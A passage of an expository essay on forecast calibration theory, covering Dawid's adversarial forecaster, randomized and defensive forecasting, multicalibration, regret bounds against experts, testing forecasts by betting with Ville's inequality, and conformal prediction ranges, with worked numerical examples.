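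Dawid also showed that calibration causes trouble for subjectivists. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that, in their opinion, tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Over 100 days, the maximum exceeds it 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of this was less than one in a billion, and most people would start naming higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster's opinions already take account of everything known each evening, so the forecaster must regard the 100 results as independent tosses of a fair coin, and the record gives no reason to change. More generally, coherent forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, whatever their record so far. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster would be so confident.

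### An opponent who defeats every fixed method

Dawid thought it doubtful but not impossible that some method could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) answered with a counterexample in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In it, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. If the forecaster says 30%, for example, it rains with probability 80%. The proportion of rainy days therefore doesn't match the forecast, whatever it is, so the forecasts are never calibrated.

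Dawid's own version involves no chance. An opponent works out the next forecast, makes it rain if the forecast is below 50%, and keeps the day dry otherwise. Every forecast below 50% is therefore too low by more than 50 percentage points, and every other forecast is too high by at least 50 points. If the forecaster reacts by raising the low forecasts above 50%, the opponent keeps those days dry.

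Drivers who avoid a road because of a congestion forecast come close to doing this, though weather does not. The result also matters for ordinary data, because it means that no fixed method can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence.

In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra solved this problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* by letting the forecaster randomize. The opponent may know the method and everything that has happened so far, but must choose the next outcome before the forecaster's random number generator runs. Foster later published a simpler proof, and its main step is easy to follow with whole-number percentages.

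The forecaster keeps a tally for each percentage, equal to the number of events that followed that forecast minus the number expected. The tally for 0% can never be negative, because the expected number is zero, and the tally for 100% can never be positive. So either some tally is zero, in which case the forecaster announces that percentage, or the tally is positive at one percentage and negative at the next one up.

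Suppose the tally is +6 for 40% and −3 for 41%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 41% with probability 2/3. If the event happens, the tally for the chosen percentage goes up by 0.60 or 0.59, and if it doesn't, the tally goes down by 0.40 or 0.41. To see whether the tallies are moving away from zero on balance, we multiply each tally by its change and average:

- If the event happens: 1/3 × 6 × 0.60 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.59 = 0.02.
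- If it doesn't: −1/3 × 6 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 3 × 0.41 = 0.02.

The result is the same tiny number whatever the opponent chooses. The tallies can still grow, but only about as fast as they would by chance.

A finer scale makes each forecast more exact but adds tallies to keep under control. *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026) explains how to balance the two effects. With m possible forecasts and T rounds, the tallies contribute an error of about √(mT), and the coarseness of the scale contributes about T/m. The total is smallest, at about T^(2/3), when m is about T^(1/3). For a million forecasts, ignoring constants, that means 100 possible values and a calibration error of about 10,000 events, or 1% of the rounds. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) puts the best achievable error between about T^0.54 and slightly below T^(2/3), which is roughly 1,700 to 10,000 for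 a million forecasts.

### Correcting the last mistake

A forecaster doesn't need randomness if we change the definition of calibration slightly. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) showed how, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an elementary account. It starts with the easy goal of making the average forecast match the average outcome.

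The forecaster keeps a running error, the total of the outcomes so far minus the total of the forecasts. If the running error is positive, the next forecast is 1 (certain to happen). Otherwise it is 0. For the outcomes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, this gives:

| Round | Running error before | Forecast | Outcome | Running error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
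| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts and the outcomes both add up to 3, but four of the five forecasts are wrong. Their average squared error is 0.8, whereas forecasting 50% every time would have given 0.25.

From the second round on, each forecast simply repeats the last outcome. The running error is always equal to the last outcome too, so it can never exceed 1, and after T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T. This is true of every sequence, including one that an opponent designs. (Perdomo and Recht write the rule so that the forecast is also 1 when the running error is exactly zero. That keeps the error small as well, but it no longer repeats the last outcome.)

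Vovk and colleagues set the harder goal of calibration at every level of forecast. For each possible forecast p, the forecaster adds up the past errors, giving the most weight to rounds with forecasts close to p. If the total is positive for every p, events have happened more often than forecast at every level, and the forecaster says 100%. If it is negative for every p, the forecaster says 0%. Otherwise the total is zero at some p, because it changes smoothly with p, and the forecaster announces that p. Past errors near that value cancel out, so neither outcome can add to an existing imbalance.

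They tried this method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of ones so far. After the change to zeros, the defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly, while Laplace's rule would still have been at about 25% after the thousandth zero. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose but paused around 50%, which would have been a sensible forecast if the random bits had returned. So correcting past mistakes can produce sensible forecasts, at least when the data keep the same pattern for long stretches.

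Dawid's opponent can still make each of these forecasts wrong, but the forecasts approach 50%, some from just below and some from just above. The opponent makes the event happen after a forecast of 49.999% and prevents it after 50.001%. Anyone who reads the forecasts with limited precision sees a long series of 50% forecasts, with the event happening about half the time.

This is why the method needs a modified definition of calibration, called smooth calibration, under which a test must treat nearly identical forecasts nearly identically. This seems reasonable, since nobody would act differently on 49.999% and 50.001%. Perdomo and Recht calculate that the smooth calibration error after T rounds is at most √(2T), or about 1,400 events in a million rounds. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* proved in November 2026 that no method can improve on √T by more than a constant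 factor.

### Treating outcomes as draws from the forecasts

If a forecaster's errors cancel out in the right groups of cases, we can do many calculations as if each outcome had been drawn at random with the forecast probability. Perdomo and Recht prove this as a lemma. Calculating a lender's profits is one example.

Suppose a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $5. The lender approved 6,000 loans with an average forecast default probability of 5%. If the defaults were random draws from the forecasts, the expected profit would be 6,000 × (0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $5), or $4,200. In fact, 310 borrowers defaulted instead of the expected 300. The lender made $5,690 on the repaid loans and lost $1,550 on the defaults, for a profit of $4,140. This is $60 less than expected because each of the 10 extra defaults lowered profit by $6, the $1 not earned plus the $5 lost.

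The lemma generalizes this arithmetic. For any quantity that depends on a case's features, forecast and outcome, the difference between its actual total and its expected total under the forecasts equals the sum, over all cases, of the forecast error times the amount by which the outcome changes the quantity. The two totals are therefore close if the forecaster keeps that sum small. Correcting for past errors in the way described above does this even if an opponent picks the outcomes after seeing the forecasts. A sharp cut-off, such as approving everyone below one in six, complicates this a little because the lender's decision jumps at the cut-off, but the forecaster can again get round the jump by randomizing between two nearly equal forecasts.

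The lemma connects calibration to outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. We make a fake copy of a record by replacing each outcome with the toss of a coin whose probability of heads is the forecast. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test from a list chosen beforehand gives noticeably different results on the real record and the fake one. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that ordinary calibration is the special case in which the tests can use only forecasts and outcomes.

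The lender who forecasts 10% for everyone passes all such tests if 1,000 of 10,000 applicants default. But if 600 of the defaulters are among the 2,000 applicants who had missed a payment before, the forecasts fail a test that also uses the features, because a fake record would have only about 200 defaults in that group. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list as well as overall. Perdomo notes that it is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability when the outcomes are yes or no, as long as the list of groups matches the list of tests. The procedure for reconciling two lenders' models corrects the same kind of error in the groups where the models disagree.

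Defensive forecasting can keep errors small in many groups at once, without any assumption about where the cases come from. Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into overlapping groups, with no borrower in more than four. Perdomo and Recht's bound implies that after 10,000 loans, the predicted and actual numbers of defaults differ by at most √(4 × 10,000), or 200, in every group. For a group of 5,000 borrowers, that is 4 percentage points. For a group of 200, the bound is uninformative, because the numbers couldn't differ by more than 200 anyway.

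Gopalan and Hu argue for calibration by considering the people who use the forecasts. Suppose getting caught in the rain is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry one whenever it is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, because among days with the same forecast, the fraction with rain equals the forecast. People who weigh the two outcomes differently can use the same forecasts with their own cut-offs, and the forecaster needn't know anything about them. Gopalan and Hu's survey assumes a distribution over days, but the argument works equally well for a finite record, where the fraction of rainy days can be counted.

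### Doing as well as the best expert

Calibration compares forecasts with frequencies. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, contrasts this with treating a prediction as a decision, which can be good or bad but not true or false. On the second view, we judge a series of predictions by its total loss. Without a distribution, we have no Bayes-optimal predictor to compare that loss with, so theorists use regret, the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best rule in a fixed comparison set. Once the outcomes are known, we can calculate regret exactly.

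Suppose K experts each announce a probability in every round, and a forecaster sees their probabilities before announcing one too. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proves that the forecaster can keep total squared error at most (ln K)/2 above the best expert's, for any sequence of outcomes. With 1,000 experts, this bound is about 3.5, regardless of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 loans, the forecaster's average squared error is therefore at most 0.00035 higher than that of the expert who turned out best.

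The forecaster starts each of the K experts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each round by e^(2d), where d is the forecaster's squared error minus the expert's. In every round, there is a forecast that keeps the sum of the scores from increasing, whatever the outcome. The sum therefore never exceeds K, and neither does any single score, so no expert's total squared error can ever be more than (ln K)/2 below the forecaster's.

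The experts may even adjust their advice to the forecaster's own number, as long as the advice changes smoothly with that number. For example, one expert could always propose the number halfway between the forecaster's and 50%. Vovk suggests such an expert because people tend to make forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. If the forecaster were consistently overconfident, this expert would do better than the forecaster by more than the theorem allows.

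A forecaster can have low regret and still predict poorly if the experts it is compared with are poor. In the invented country, 5% of borrowers default in good years and 15% in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally common, an expert who always predicts 5% and one who always predicts 15% both have an average squared error of 0.0925. Always predicting 10% would give 0.09, and knowing in advance what kind of year was coming would give 0.0875. A forecaster compared only with the two experts might do no better than 0.0925 and still have almost no regret. The lender could add an expert who watches unemployment figures, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this expert will be any good.

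Regret is also computed on the outcomes that actually occurred. Vovk describes the forecaster in these theorems as a "small" decision maker, whose decisions don't affect what happens next. If a lender's forecast raises a borrower's interest rate and so causes a default, another expert is scored on that same default, although the borrower might have repaid if the lender had followed that expert.

### Betting against a forecaster

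Vovk also sees a prediction as a statement that evidence can refute. Someone who doubts a forecaster can test the forecasts by betting at the odds they imply.

Suppose a forecaster says 30% every day. A sceptic starts with $1 and buys tickets that cost 30 cents each and pay $1 if the event happens. Each day the sceptic buys as many tickets as there are dollars left. One dollar then becomes $1.70 if the event happens and 70 cents if it doesn't, and in general each round multiplies the capital by

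1 + (y − p).

If the event happens on 10 of 20 days, in any order, the sceptic's capital is multiplied by 1.7¹⁰ × 0.7¹⁰, or about 5.7. If it happens on six days, as the forecaster expected, the sceptic is left with 16 cents of each dollar.

If the event really has a 30% chance each day, the bet is fair, because 0.3 × $1.70 + 0.7 × $0.70 = $1. The sceptic's expected capital therefore stays at $1 forever. This leads to an inequality due to Jean Ville, who made the decisive objection to von Mises's theory of randomness:

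P(the capital ever reaches C) ≤ 1/C.

To see why, imagine many sceptics who each stop betting once they reach $C. Their average wealth is still $1 and none of them is in debt, so at most one in C of them can have $C.

If the forecasts were right, the sceptic had at most a 17.5% chance of ever reaching $5.70, so this is weak evidence against them. The usual calculation, the chance of 10 or more events in 20 days, gives 4.8%, but it is valid only if we decide in advance to stop after 20 days. Someone who checks it every day and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will eventually reject even perfect forecasts. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the sceptic ever reaches a given sum, so the sceptic may stop or continue at any time. If the event also happens on 10 of the next 20 days, the sceptic will have $32, and the chance of ever reaching that sum is at most 3.1% if the forecasts are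 right.

The sceptic can also bet on behalf of a rival forecaster. Dawid and Vovk describe a bet in which each round multiplies the capital by the probability the rival gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. The capital is then how many times more probable the record was under the rival's forecasts than under the forecaster's. For a rival who said 50%, it is (0.5/0.3)¹⁰ × (0.5/0.7)¹⁰, which is also 5.7.

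These tests follow the prequential principle because the bets depend only on the forecasts the sceptic has seen. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) argues that neither side has to commit to a strategy in advance. We can therefore test a research team that changes its design and its probabilities after each experiment.

Betting against forecasts is at least as powerful as ordinary statistical testing. According to Vovk and colleagues, if an event has a probability below 1% under the forecasts, some betting strategy multiplies its starting capital by more than 100 whenever the event happens. Betting can also detect patterns that von Mises's selection rules miss, such as heads always staying ahead of tails in a sequence of coin flips.

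But a forecaster who knows how the sceptic will bet can keep the sceptic from winning. Vovk and colleagues prove that if the stake changes continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always choose a forecast that prevents the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever happens next. If the sceptic would buy tickets at a price of 20% and sell them at 40%, the stake must be zero at some price in between, so the forecaster announces that price. This is the general form of defensive forecasting, and the calibration methods above are responses to particular sceptics. Never having lost money to a sceptic is therefore weaker evidence that a forecaster understands the subject, because the forecaster may only know how the sceptic bets.

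### Ranges instead of probabilities

Many forecasts are quantities, such as the length of a patient's wait at a clinic, and people want to know how far off the forecasts may be. Conformal prediction turns any method's forecasts into ranges. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) places it in the same game-theoretic tradition as testing by betting.

Suppose a clinic tests a program that predicts waiting times on 99 recent patients whose times weren't used to build it. The clinic calculates how far off each prediction was and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 12 minutes. If the program predicts 40 minutes for the next patient, the clinic announces a range of 28 to 52 minutes. If the new patient and the other 99 are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so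 at most 12 minutes (ignoring ties).

This is true even if the program predicts badly, though its ranges will then be wide. But the 90% is an average over patients. If the ranges always contain the waiting time for the 80% of patients with simple problems, but only half the time for the other 20%, the average is still 90%. And if the clinic loses a doctor next week, the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the 90% is no longer guaranteed.

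Online versions of the method drop the exchangeability assumption and adjust the ranges as results come in. For example, the clinic could widen the margin by 9 minutes after every miss and narrow it by 1 minute after every success. Suppose that after 1,000 patients the margin is 50 minutes wider than at the start. If there were m misses, then 9m − (1,000 − m) = 50, so m = 105. This arithmetic holds for any sequence of patients, so about a tenth of the ranges must miss unless the margin keeps growing.

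Perdomo and Recht show that the clinic could meet that guarantee without looking at any waiting times. It could announce a range of zero to infinity for nine patients out of ten and an impossible range for the tenth, and exactly 90% of its ranges would be right. They propose a stricter standard, under which the ranges must be right about 90% of the time within each group on a list, where a group can depend on the range announced as well as on the patient. The clinic's method fails this test because the infinite ranges are always right and the impossible ones never are.

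Their method for meeting the stricter standard randomizes between two nearly equal forecasts. Unlike the simpler methods, it assumes that each waiting time comes from a probability distribution, which may differ for every patient but can't concentrate too much probability in a narrow interval. Without some such condition, an opponent could place each outcome exactly between the two forecasts. This is a weak form of the old assumption that doesn't require the patients to have anything in common.

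### What the guarantees leave open

All of these theorems concern the whole record, so they allow long stretches of bad forecasts. After 10,000 days, smooth calibration permits a total error of about 141 events. A forecaster could give a 30% chance of rain on each of the next 100 days and see rain on all of them. That would add 70 to the error, which may still be within the limit. The methods above would react sooner, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

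Perdomo and Recht say that "no algorithm can guarantee the future will look like the past". They separate an ordinary prediction into a calculation from past data and an assumption that the future will resemble the past. If a basketball player has made 80% of free throws so far, anyone can calculate the 80%. Using it for the next throw also requires assuming that whatever produces the player's successes is stable, and nothing in the record can establish that. A defensive forecaster does the calculation extremely well, but in their view its forecasts are valuable only if the comparison set or the groups happen to capture what matters. They say calibration in particular "doesn't mean much" beyond giving people a shared way to read a forecast.

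Proponents put more weight on robustness. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* presents its methods as giving valid estimates of uncertainty "regardless of how data evolves", including when data change unpredictably or an adversary manipulates them. Vovk argues that if forecasts are known to agree with reality, we can make good decisions by choosing whatever would be best if the forecasts were correct. If the economy changes, a model that was trained once and never updated can stay wrong for years, whereas a method that keeps correcting itself can't stay wrong in the same direction for long without breaking its guarantee.

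A forecaster also loses very little accuracy by preparing for the worst case. Perdomo and Recht turn an online method into an ordinary predictor by picking one of its past rules at random for each new case, as Perdomo did for forecasts that change their outcomes. If the data are i.i.d., the expected squared error of this predictor exceeds that of the best of K experts by at most about (ln K)/n after n cases, and no method can make the excess shrink faster than 1/n.

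The two sides agree about the theorems and disagree mainly about what "valid" means. If a 90% range is valid because 90% of past ranges contained the actual wait, the guarantee is enough. But a patient who asks how long tomorrow's wait will be wants more than a record of past accuracy, and the clinic can answer only by assuming that tomorrow will be like some identifiable part of the past.

The guarantees also depend on fast feedback. In each of these games, the forecaster learns one outcome before making the next forecast. A weather forecaster is in that position, but a lender who makes five-year loans may issue tens of thousands of forecasts before finding out how the first loan ended. By the time the lender can see from the running error that the forecasts were too low, it has already made the loans.
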